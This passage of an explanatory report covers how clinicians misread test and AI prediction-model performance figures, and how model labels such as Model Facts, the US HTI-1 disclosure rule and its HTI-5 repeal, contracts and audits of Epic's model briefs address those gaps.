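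Results vary with the question asked and the people tested. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported the share of participants who correctly worked out the probability of disease, it ranged from 0% to 61%. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. Participants also misinterpreted negative results, and in one study 56% thought disease was more likely after a negative test than before it.

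When researchers offered a choice of definitions, 76% to 88% of clinicians picked the right one for sensitivity and 80% to 88% for specificity. In a study that compared sensitivity with PPV, 76% picked the right definition for sensitivity and 61% for PPV. Recognizing a definition is easier than producing one. Of 50 Australian general practitioners, 13 said they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but in interviews only one of the 13 could define any of them. Clinicians who say in interviews that they are familiar with performance metrics may therefore be unable to define them.

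Experience doesn't seem to help much. Two of the studies found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In another, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced doctors. Whiting and colleagues found no study that tested whether health professionals understood the AUC.

### When the starting estimate is too high

The Casscells question is a puzzle with invented numbers, and doctors might do better with the kinds of patients they see every week, so Morgan and colleagues also described four such patients. They asked for the probability of disease before a test and after each possible result, then compared the answers with ranges that a panel of doctors had drawn from published research.

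| Condition | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: median answer | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Clinicians' estimates were already too high before any test. Morgan and colleagues used each person's estimates before and after a test to work out the likelihood ratio that person had in effect applied. For a chest X-ray showing pneumonia, the median was 4.8, compared with 2.6 in the evidence, so clinicians did overreact to the result. But their high starting estimates contributed more to the error. Someone who began at 80% and applied the correct ratio would still reach 91%, while someone who began within the evidence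 range and overreacted would reach 62% to 78%. The overreaction was much larger for the heart test, where the typical ratio was 21 and the evidence supported less than 3.

Doctors' stated treatment plans suggest that their errors extend beyond percentages to how they would treat patients. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% would still give antibiotics for pneumonia, and 71% would give them to a man with bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The pneumonia result is debatable, because the patient had a fever, a productive cough and abnormal breath sounds, and not every doctor would accept 42% as the upper limit. The answers on breast cancer are harder to defend. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found an even higher median estimate of 10% before testing, when the evidence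 supported 0.2%.

A clinician who knows only an alert's sensitivity and specificity has to guess the prevalence to calculate the PPV, and in most of these estimates the first error was in the prevalence. If the label gives the PPV on her own unit, she doesn't have to guess the prevalence or do the calculation.

These surveys can't show how people judge an alert after seeing dozens of others that month. A nurse who has just seen nine false alarms may well underestimate the risk when the next alert comes.

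### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts of people from a single group, not converted to percentages. Whiting and colleagues reproduce a mammography question in two versions, one using probabilities and the other natural frequencies. In the first, a woman has a 1% probability of breast cancer, and her probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 10% if she doesn't. In the second, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of these 10, 8 will have a positive mammogram, and so will 99 of the 990 women without cancer.

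Both forms lead to an answer of about 7%, but the second leaves the reader only one step, dividing 8 by 8 + 99. The percentages for women with and without cancer refer to groups of very different sizes, so the reader has to account for those sizes before comparing the percentages. Counts of "80 in 100 women with cancer" and "10 in 100 without" would have the same drawback, since they don't show how few women have cancer.

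Five studies in the review compared the two forms, and health professionals were more accurate with natural frequencies in all of them. One was a randomized trial that also tested a diagram. The shares of correct answers were:

| | No diagram | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 23% | 68% |
| Natural frequencies | 48% | 73% |

The diagram and natural frequencies each helped a great deal on their own. Adding natural frequencies to the diagram raised the share of correct answers by only 5 percentage points, and more than a quarter of people still got the answer wrong with both. In the two studies that also measured time, people spent about 25% longer on the probability versions.

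Psychologists have argued for nearly two decades about why natural frequencies work. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes general agreement that it helps to show the groups within groups, such as the women with cancer among those who test positive. That would explain why a diagram can provide much of the same benefit.

A label for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan could state that, of every 1,000 patients, 41 develop sepsis, and that the model flags about 25 of them, misses 16, and also flags about 163 patients without sepsis. A nurse can work out the PPV, sensitivity and workload from these counts, but a hospital elsewhere would need its own.

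### Understanding a model's documentation

Few studies have tested how well people understand a prediction model's documentation. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites one by Frey and colleagues (2025), in which participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its table of performance and validation results. The 24 people at their workshop, who came from several disciplines, read documentation for a sepsis model and understood 65% of it on average. Jargon, unexplained abbreviations and dense data made it hard to understand.

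The Maastricht participants had preferred the first page of Model Facts to the other two formats they saw. People can evidently prefer a label that others fail to understand, so asking clinicians which version they like does not test whether they understand it.

Participants in a 2018 pilot survey did much better, but the 534 of them were members of the public, not clinicians. They answered 92% of the questions correctly after short lessons that used weather forecasts and grids of icons to explain sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals. The score doesn't show how much the lessons taught them, because they were unusually good with numbers, they took the test immediately after the lessons, and nobody measured what they knew beforehand.

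They had the most difficulty with intervals. They could usually read the numbers (94% correct) but were less often right about what an interval implied (83%). The researchers suspected that participants were in the habit of assuming bigger is better, which is true of sensitivity and specificity but not of the width of an interval. If clinicians make the same mistake, some could take Mr Bell's 5–45% as a stronger result than Mrs Ames's 17–23%.

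### Accurate and biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest experiment here on clinicians' decisions. It was a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read written cases (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

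The Hospitalist describes an experiment in which each clinician first reviewed two cases without a model, to measure their baseline accuracy. They then reviewed six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one, and a ninth case with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the model's predictions either alone or with explanations based on the X-ray image.

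| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. If those effects stayed the same whatever the mix of cases, a model without explanations would lower overall accuracy once more than about one in five of its predictions was biased.

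Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that they protect clinicians, though it can't exclude a worthwhile benefit. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which clinicians could have noticed.

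These explanations covered what the model had relied on in one image. A label gives different information, such as which patients the developers studied and how often the model is wrong. The trial did not test whether a plain warning that the model was unreliable in patients over 80 would have worked better. With such a warning, clinicians would at least not have to spot the fault themselves, but someone would have to discover the fault before the warning could be written.

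### Trust and correct decisions

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A display that increases trust reduces under-reliance and may increase over-reliance by just as much. Suppose two displays accompany the same 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
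| False alerts followed | 86 of 95 | 45 of 95 |
| All alerts followed | 90% | 60% |

Display A would look better in a study that measured only how often staff followed the software. But with display B, staff find just as many patients with the event and make 41 fewer unnecessary responses.

Many studies of explanations measure trust or satisfaction. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians' trust in eye disease software depended on the type of explanation, the software's performance, and their own judgement and experience. This finding is useful to designers but doesn't show whether the clinicians trusted the right outputs. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. One of them, a randomized comparison with 118 non-experts, found that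 explanations showing how an image would have to change to alter the prediction scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Another of the eight measured the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans without software, then with its predictions, then with predictions and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The three conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the first increase.

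Explanations can also have mixed effects within one group. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led some participants to rely too much on the model, added to their work, and did little to help people understand the model's limits. But they helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff.

Under-reliance is harder to recognize. In an experiment with UK general practitioners, seeing the output of QCancer, a cancer risk model, changed how inclined they were to refer the patient in 26% of cases but reversed the decision in only 3%. The changes brought decisions closer to clinical guidelines, so the small number of reversals may reflect reluctance to take useful advice, but it may also mean that most of the original decisions were right.

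### Showing performance figures and uncertainty

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) comes closer to testing the contents of a label, because one group of clinicians saw performance figures for the algorithm. The researchers chose figures good enough for clinical use and did not vary them, so the experiment can't show whether clinicians would have relied less on a worse algorithm. All of the algorithm's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to follow it, even a misleading display, would have improved their accuracy.

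A fair test needs both correct and incorrect predictions, performance figures that differ between groups, and a sensible definition of a good decision. For example, a nurse may learn that only 13% of her sepsis alerts are correct. If a two-minute check is worthwhile at any risk above 2%, she should still check every flagged patient. An experiment that counted each check on a patient without sepsis as over-reliance would give her a better score for ignoring alerts.

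Experiments on uncertainty intervals need a similar design, because the intervals should matter mainly when the doctor can find out more. An experiment could let some doctors order another test and require others to decide immediately. If a wide interval made doctors hesitate even when they couldn't order a test, showing it would do harm.

Papers on tools already in use often don't explain how the threshold was chosen. Gray and colleagues found that only 35 of the papers on tools that sorted patients into classes explained the sorting rule, and 17 of those 35 used an arbitrary threshold.

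### From written cases to the ward

In a vignette study, a clinician considers one patient, with all the relevant facts and as much time as she likes. On a ward, she may get an alert while looking after several other patients, and must first decide whether to interrupt what she is doing. Half of the predictions in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues came from a biased model, whereas a hospital's software might make a particular error so rarely that staff stop looking for it. Participants may also take less care than they would with a real patient, because nobody in a vignette can be harmed. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* acknowledges that some participants rushed the questionnaire, and that written cases leave out visible signs of distress.

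Simulation can restore some of the realism of a clinical decision. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors worked in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. They assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, and the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and blood pressure drugs for the next hour. Software gave them recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. This is much closer to a real decision than ticking a box, though the doctors still knew it was an exercise.

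Experiments also tend to show people the information directly, while a hospital may put it behind a link. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial of ways to present diagnostic information, which also offered doctors an optional tutorial. The odds that a doctor opened the tutorial rose by 18% with each knowledge question the doctor had answered correctly, so those who most needed the help were the least likely to use it. If a model's label is behind a link, the clinicians who most need it could likewise be the least likely to open it.

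A hospital could test the information during routine care. Duke's message to charge nurses rates a patient as HIGH risk without stating how often that rating is wrong. The hospital could send half of its units the same message with a line added that gives the local PPV as a count, such as "about 1 in 7 patients with this alert deteriorate". It could then compare the two groups of units on how quickly nurses responded, how many patients they assessed, and how many patients deteriorated unnoticed.

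## Labels and rules for disclosing model information

Duke's message to charge nurses omits how often a HIGH rating is wrong, but Duke also produced one of the best-known attempts to give clinicians such facts. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues there published a one-page label for the doctors and nurses who use the hospital's Sepsis Watch model, in a format they called Model Facts. The label is laid out like the nutrition panel on a food packet and, like a medicine leaflet, gives the model's purpose, performance, directions for use and warnings.

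In version 2 of the format, Duke's team added the facts that a new US rule required from software vendors, so the format also helps people who check that a product complies.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, designed its Applied Model Card for hospitals that are choosing a product. The vendor fills in the card, which has space for the intended use, warnings, and results on usefulness, fairness and safety, with an explanation of each test and the data behind it. Vendors choose their own measures, so a hospital comparing two sepsis models may find an AUC on one card and a PPV on the other.

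TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for researchers writing about prediction models. The items cover how they defined the outcome, justified the sample size and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. Its main users are authors, journal editors and people who assess evidence. An article can satisfy every item and still describe a poor model, because the checklist is only about reporting.

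### Reading the Sepsis Watch label

The 2020 label fits on one page, and a nurse could look there for most of the facts discussed so far:

| Fact | What the label gives |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in Duke University Hospital's emergency department |
| Output | A probability, from 0% to 100%, of sepsis within four hours |
| Alert threshold | None |
| Sensitivity and PPV | At 60% sensitivity, a PPV of 14% in the first test and 20% in a test on later patients |
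| Prevalence | 18.9% in the first test, 6.4% in the later one |
| AUC | 0.88 in the first test, 0.94 in the later one |
| Calibration | None |
| Validation site | Duke only, with the results for live use and other hospitals still "TBD" |
| Warnings | Not for intensive care, for a second episode of sepsis, or for other hospitals without further testing |

A PPV of 20% means that one in five alerts is right. The label doesn't give the score at which the model reaches 60% sensitivity, so a nurse who sees a risk of 45% on the screen can't tell whether the PPV applies to that patient.

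She also can't tell whether 45% means 45%, because the label has no calibration plot or O:E ratio.

In the first test, the PPV (14%) is lower than the prevalence (18.9%), which would normally mean that flagged patients were less likely than average to have sepsis. That is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.88. The likely explanation is that the prevalence is based on hospital stays and the PPV on hourly predictions, but readers have to infer this.

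The warnings are better because they are specific enough to act on. An intensive care nurse who sees a score knows from them that the developers never tested the model on patients like hers. The label also advises hospitals to stop using the model if clinical staff doubt its usefulness or the underlying data change substantially.

The label's small print defines sepsis as signs of inflammation, organ damage and an order for a blood culture at the same time. The blood culture requirement leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, like the invented Ms Hale. Few nurses would notice this, but a hospital committee with an hour to spend on the label might.

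### What HTI-1 required

Model Facts was voluntary. In December 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced HTI-1, the first US rule to require such information from vendors. The department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying health record software. Vendors don't have to seek certification, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and HHS reported that more than 96% of hospitals used it.

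From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool also had to include 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes in the rule. A tool counted as predictive if it had learned relationships from training data, whether by logistic regression or a more complex method. A points score that a committee of doctors had drawn up by hand did not count.

The attributes fall into nine groups:

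| Subject | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces and the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Situations where users should not apply it, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, use of inputs such as race or age, how representative the data were, and their relevance to the intended setting |
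| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where it took place, who did it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data, and any studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the developer or hospital tracks validity and fairness, and the results in local data |
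| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

This list covers much of what clinicians asked for in interviews, including exclusions from the training data, which the Maastricht participants found missing from Model Facts. It also covers external validation and local performance, which matter more to a ward than the developer's results on its own data.

The rule required a measure of validity but did not specify which measure or set a minimum. A vendor could comply by reporting only an AUC, even a poor one. The vendor did not have to state the PPV at the hospital's alert threshold, show a calibration plot, or explain whether its figures were calculated per patient or per prediction. If the rule had existed when Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model, the company could have entered the AUC from its own tests, and a hospital would have had no warning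 of the much lower AUC that researchers later found in Michigan.

Vendors could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including those on external validation and local performance. A model could therefore comply even if no one had tested it outside the place where it was built. A hospital that sees an attribute marked this way at least knows what to ask about.

Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that HTI-1 applied to tools that vendors supplied with their certified software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for hospitals, says hospitals must also be able to provide all 31 attributes for models they build themselves. A hospital may sensibly adopt that as its own policy, but HTI-1 did not require it, because the rule set conditions for software developers seeking certification. For a model the vendor did not supply, the software only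 had to include fields for the attributes, which could stay empty.

HTI-1 required certified software to let a limited set of users, identified by the hospital, open plain-language descriptions of a model's attributes. The descriptions did not have to appear on the alert itself, and a hospital could give access to its informatics staff but not to the nurses who received the alerts.

### The repeal

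On 22 December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to comply with the model card requirements, ONC released a proposal to remove them. The proposal, called HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December, and ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) invited comments until 27 February 2026. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the aim is to "fully remove" the model card requirements.

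The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, is milder overall than the proposed one. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, but it keeps the proposed changes for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule ends the duty to show source attributes and keep them up to date, as well as a separate duty to manage the risks of each tool.

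ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Some unrelated parts of the rule take effect on 1 January 2027, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) confirms the December date for the source attributes and risk management. The requirement therefore stays in force until then. ONC announced in April 2025 that it would not enforce some certification duties, but those duties concerned other kinds of reporting.

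### The dispute over who reads the labels

In its proposal, ONC gave four reasons, which California's attorney general quotes and answers in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). The first is that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to use the attributes. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened them.

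The first half of this argument is well supported. Clinicians said in interviews that they had little time to read about models, and people who read one set of documentation for a sepsis model understood only about two-thirds of it. The second half is weaker because vendors did not have to publish how often anyone opened the attributes, and ONC was writing within a year of the requirement's start. A vendor's access logs could show how often its own customers opened them.

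The labels could still be useful even if a log showed that nurses never opened them. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Such a team may open a label only once, before the software goes live. If it then rejects the model or raises the threshold, that decision affects every alert the hospital would have had, or 7,300 a year at 20 alerts a day.

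An inquiry that California began in August 2022 found evidence that hospitals need this information. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on their vendors' word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and reported that vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data without checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began before HTI-1 applied, so it is good evidence of the problem but cannot show how far the labels solved it.

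The letter also cites a CHAI survey from March 2025, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The respondents were members of an organization that promotes transparency, and people can rate transparency as important without reading the information disclosed.

ONC's second reason is that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared. It found no published research showing that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. California offers no such research either, but replies that ONC should revise the labels if they are hard to use. Revision would fit the evidence on comprehension, since the faults in documents like the Sepsis Watch label, such as a PPV given without its threshold, can be fixed.

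The third reason is uneven treatment. Certified developers told ONC it was "unacceptable" that other companies selling similar tools did not face the same oversight. Their complaint had merit, but the rule did cover health record vendors, the most common source of these models. It could also justify extending the rule to the other companies.

ONC also argued that removing the requirement would lower costs and encourage innovation. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, but that estimate covers the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to prediction, and not just the labels. California replies that hospitals are more likely to adopt software they can trust. Neither side measured how the labels affected investment or adoption.

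ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but it kept these after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that supports the final rule, reports that health care providers feared having to verify the security features themselves, and that small and rural providers had the least power to demand them in contracts. Gayed thinks it was sensible to keep federal rules where buyers cannot easily check a product and to let vendors decide how to explain their AI. But a small hospital can't easily check which patients were in a vendor's training data either. If weak bargaining power was a good reason to keep the security criteria, it was also a reason to keep at least the attributes on training data and validation.

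Vendors may choose to keep their labels. In the Federal Register (2025), ONC argued that developers would not remove another feature, a list of patients' implanted devices, because doing so would be costly and annoy customers. The same could be true of the screens vendors have already built for source attributes. But labels need updating, and one that describes last year's version of a model may be worse than no label. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed several of ONC's changes in its statement on the final rule but did not mention model cards.

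ONC is probably right that a nurse on a night shift won't read 31 attributes, which is a good reason to give her a short summary. The people who buy and monitor the software should still be able to see all 31.

### Other duties to disclose

ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *Nonalgorithmic* counters that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

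Congress created that gap deliberately. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently and not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on this condition recommends telling users which patients the software is intended for, what inputs it uses, how it works in plain language, and what validation found. A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has some reason to disclose much of what a model label contains.

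Hospital alerts are a poor fit for this exclusion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a clinician facing an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, which would make many sepsis alerts devices. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. Software can also meet the definition of a device without having gone through FDA review. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA authorization. The FDA authorized another company's tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

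For an authorized device, a clinician can also consult the FDA's published summary of the evidence behind its decision and the device's labelling, which has to cover the intended use, directions and hazards. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe each device's data, performance and limitations, and included an example of a model card. These draft recommendations are more detailed than the general labelling rules but are not binding.

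The nondiscrimination rule issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires providers, including hospitals, to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Hospitals could learn whether a tool used such inputs from one of the 31 attributes. California argues that removing this attribute makes compliance much harder, because hospitals lose a ready source of information they still have to find.

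Section 1557 also can't replace a label, because it doesn't require anyone to report a PPV, a threshold or the results of external validation. A list of inputs would not have exposed the fault in the algorithm that gave Black patients too little extra care, because the fault was in predicting cost instead of illness.

The European Union chose a broader duty. Article 13 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must include:

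- the intended purpose and the level of accuracy, with the measures used
- known circumstances that could put health or safety at risk
- performance for particular groups of patients, where appropriate
- relevant information about the training and test data
- the measures for human oversight and the maintenance the system needs

The Act, like HTI-1, sets no minimum PPV and addresses the instructions to the organization that uses the system, so a hospital could still leave its nurses uninformed. Unlike HTI-1, it applies whether or not the software is part of a certified health record.

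An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including the duty to provide these instructions. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. EU device law already requires instructions for use, but with less detail about data and accuracy.

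### What hospitals can require by contract

Once HTI-5 takes effect, an American hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises writing them into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update to the model. A hospital could use the old federal list or CHAI's card as the contract schedule, which would spare a small hospital from designing its own. According to California's letter, CHAI had introduced its card in 36 health systems during 2025, so some vendors already have experience filling it in.

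The attributes alone would leave the gaps that HTI-1 left. A better contract would also ask for:

- the sensitivity, PPV and number of alerts per 1,000 patients at each alert threshold, and whether these count patients or predictions
- the exact definition of the event, including any clinician's orders it depends on
- a calibration plot, if the software displays probabilities
- performance using only scores from before clinicians first suspected the condition
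- a period of silent running on the hospital's own patients before anyone has to act on the alerts
- access to every score and its time, so that the hospital can check the model without the vendor's help
- notice before the vendor changes an input, the formula or the recommended threshold
- the right to publish the results

Access to the scores may be more useful than any of the vendor's figures, because a hospital can use them to calculate its own PPV and recalculate it after a pandemic or a new order set. Without the scores, it can only compare one version of the vendor's label with the next. The hospital must still find someone to do the work, and Nonalgorithmic points out that federal rules will not now require the developer to keep monitoring how a tool performs after a hospital starts using it.

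A vendor can refuse any of these terms, and a hospital that already depends on that vendor for its whole health record has little power to insist on them. Certified software must still make the source attributes available until 28 December 2026, so the hospital can at least save a dated copy and compare it with its own results later.

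## Audits of what model documentation leaves out

A hospital can check a vendor's document against a checklist and note which facts are missing. Researchers have done this on a larger scale with Epic's documents, journal articles and public summaries of medical devices. National surveys measure how many hospitals test the software themselves.

### Epic's model briefs

The most detailed audit is *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, by Lu, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford (2022). They began by collecting 15 guidelines on what developers should report, including Model Facts and the 2015 version of TRIPOD. Merging duplicates left 220 items. The guidelines had little in common, with only 12 items appearing in 10 or more of them and 77 appearing in just one.

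The team then examined Epic's model briefs, the documents that accompany its software. In March 2021 they took the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including the Deterioration Index, version 1 of the sepsis model, and models that predict readmission and falls. A few had little to do with bedside care, such as one that predicts missed appointments. Four reviewers independently decided whether each item applied to a model and whether the brief contained it, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

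The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the most complete brief contained 47%.

The 39% makes the briefs look worse than they were, because nobody would want a document with all 220 items. The guidelines asked for 28 different performance measures, for example, and many of these overlap. Leaving out the performance measures raised the median to 43%. The percentage also gives every item the same weight, so the name of whoever paid for the work counts as much as the model's sensitivity. Lu and colleagues themselves recommend looking at individual items:

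| Item | Share of briefs that contained it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the outcome | 100% |
| Intended clinical use | 100% |
| Internal validation | 100% |
| AUC | 100% |
| PPV | 67% |
| How the model handles missing data | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 42% |
| External validation | 33% |
| Results for subgroups of patients | 33% |
| NPV | 17% |
| Specificity | 8% |
| Amount of missing data | 8% |
| Calibration plot | 0% |
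| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty in the results | 0% |

The 12 briefs thoroughly described what each model was for and how Epic had built it, but they contained much less that would help a nurse judge an alert. All of them included an AUC, but only one included a specificity. A hospital needs both sensitivity and specificity to recalculate the PPV for its own prevalence, so for at least 11 of the models it would have had to work out the missing figure from others or measure it. Where the software displayed a percentage, staff had no calibration plot to check whether the event occurred in about 20% of patients given a 20% risk. At most one brief included a warning about when to stop using the model.

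### What an omission means

Half of the briefs did not explain how the model handled missing data. Any model running on a ward has to do something when a patient has no recent blood test, even if it only fills in an average, so Epic must have had a method for those models that the briefs left out.

Eight of the 12 briefs did not describe any external validation. Only Epic could tell a reader whether nobody had tested those models elsewhere or whether it had left the results out.

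What happened next helps to separate the two kinds of gap. After Lu and colleagues released a first version of their paper, Epic's data science team discussed it with them and revised some of the briefs. The team also pointed out two grading mistakes in one brief, which the researchers corrected. According to Lu and colleagues, the revised briefs included:

- confidence intervals for the performance figures
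- the method for filling in missing data
- more detail about the type of algorithm and its settings

Epic could supply everything on the list from work it had already done. The list omits external validation, which might have required new studies at other hospitals. It also omits calibration plots and subgroup results, which is harder to excuse because a developer can usually produce both from the same test data as the AUC, provided it recorded the patients' characteristics.

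A document can also get credit for an item while giving little information about it. The Stanford reviewers gave credit when they were unsure. One item was how developers had tested the model in a new setting before introducing it there, and a brief could get credit for telling the hospital to contact a support representative. A stricter audit would have lowered the score and might have made it more consistent, since pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% of their decisions.

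The completeness of a model's brief is a poor guide to the model's quality. The briefs for Epic's sepsis model and Deterioration Index each contained 63% of the applicable TRIPOD items. Measured against Model Facts, the sepsis brief scored 71% and the Deterioration Index brief 77%. But in independent studies, the sepsis model performed far worse than in Epic's own tests, while the Deterioration Index performed about as well as it had in Epic's tests. A hospital could not have predicted this difference by counting the items in each brief.

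All 12 briefs included an outcome definition, so the sepsis brief passed that item, although its definition may partly explain why the model did badly in independent tests.

### Documents written under the US disclosure rule

Lu and colleagues examined documents from 2021, well before HTI-1 required vendors to provide source attributes. Several of these attributes, particularly those on external validation and fairness, cover information missing from the old briefs. An audit could show how many vendors filled them in and how many marked them as unavailable, but nobody appears to have published one. One obstacle is probably that the attributes are not public, so an outside researcher would need a hospital's help to see them.

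HTI-1 also required developers to publish summaries of how they manage the risks of their predictive tools. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined the summaries from 35 developers and found that they varied widely in structure and detail and were often incomplete. All 35 developers had been certified as meeting the requirements, so a hospital couldn't treat certification as evidence that someone had checked the summaries for completeness.

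Even a complete summary of this kind would have limited use on a ward. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), for instance, outlines the company's practices for assessing, reducing and monitoring the risks of the predictive tools it supplies. Those practices matter to a hospital choosing a vendor, but a nurse can't learn from a description of them how many of her sepsis alerts are correct.

Once HTI-5 ends both duties, anyone auditing the source attributes will depend on what vendors still supply and on the copies hospitals have kept.

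### Published studies of prediction models

Journal articles have many of the same gaps as labels, even though they have far more room and their authors are usually free to publish unflattering results. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier review of 164 models built from health records, which found that only 12% had external validation. Just 36% came with information on patients' race, and 8% with information on their socioeconomic status.

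Askar, Tafavvoghi and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, reviewed 116 studies of models that predict hospital admission or readmission. They searched for work published up to October 2023. Of the 116 studies:

- 105 gave an AUC
- 37 gave only one performance measure, such as the AUC or accuracy, with no sensitivity or specificity
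- 28 used any method of calibration
- 52 did not mention missing values at all
- 17 tested the model on patients who came after those in the training data, and three of these did so in real time
- six put the model into clinical practice

The share of studies that reported calibration, 24%, is higher than in Epic's briefs but still low for models whose main output is a risk estimate. Nearly a third of the studies did not report enough for a reader to calculate how many alerts would be false at any threshold.

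Askar and colleagues also scored most of the studies against TRIPOD, and the results look better. The median item on the 20-item version they used was present in 77% of studies. The nine studies that reported following TRIPOD scored between 16 and 19 out of 20. The checklist may not explain their high scores, because researchers who use one are probably more careful anyway.

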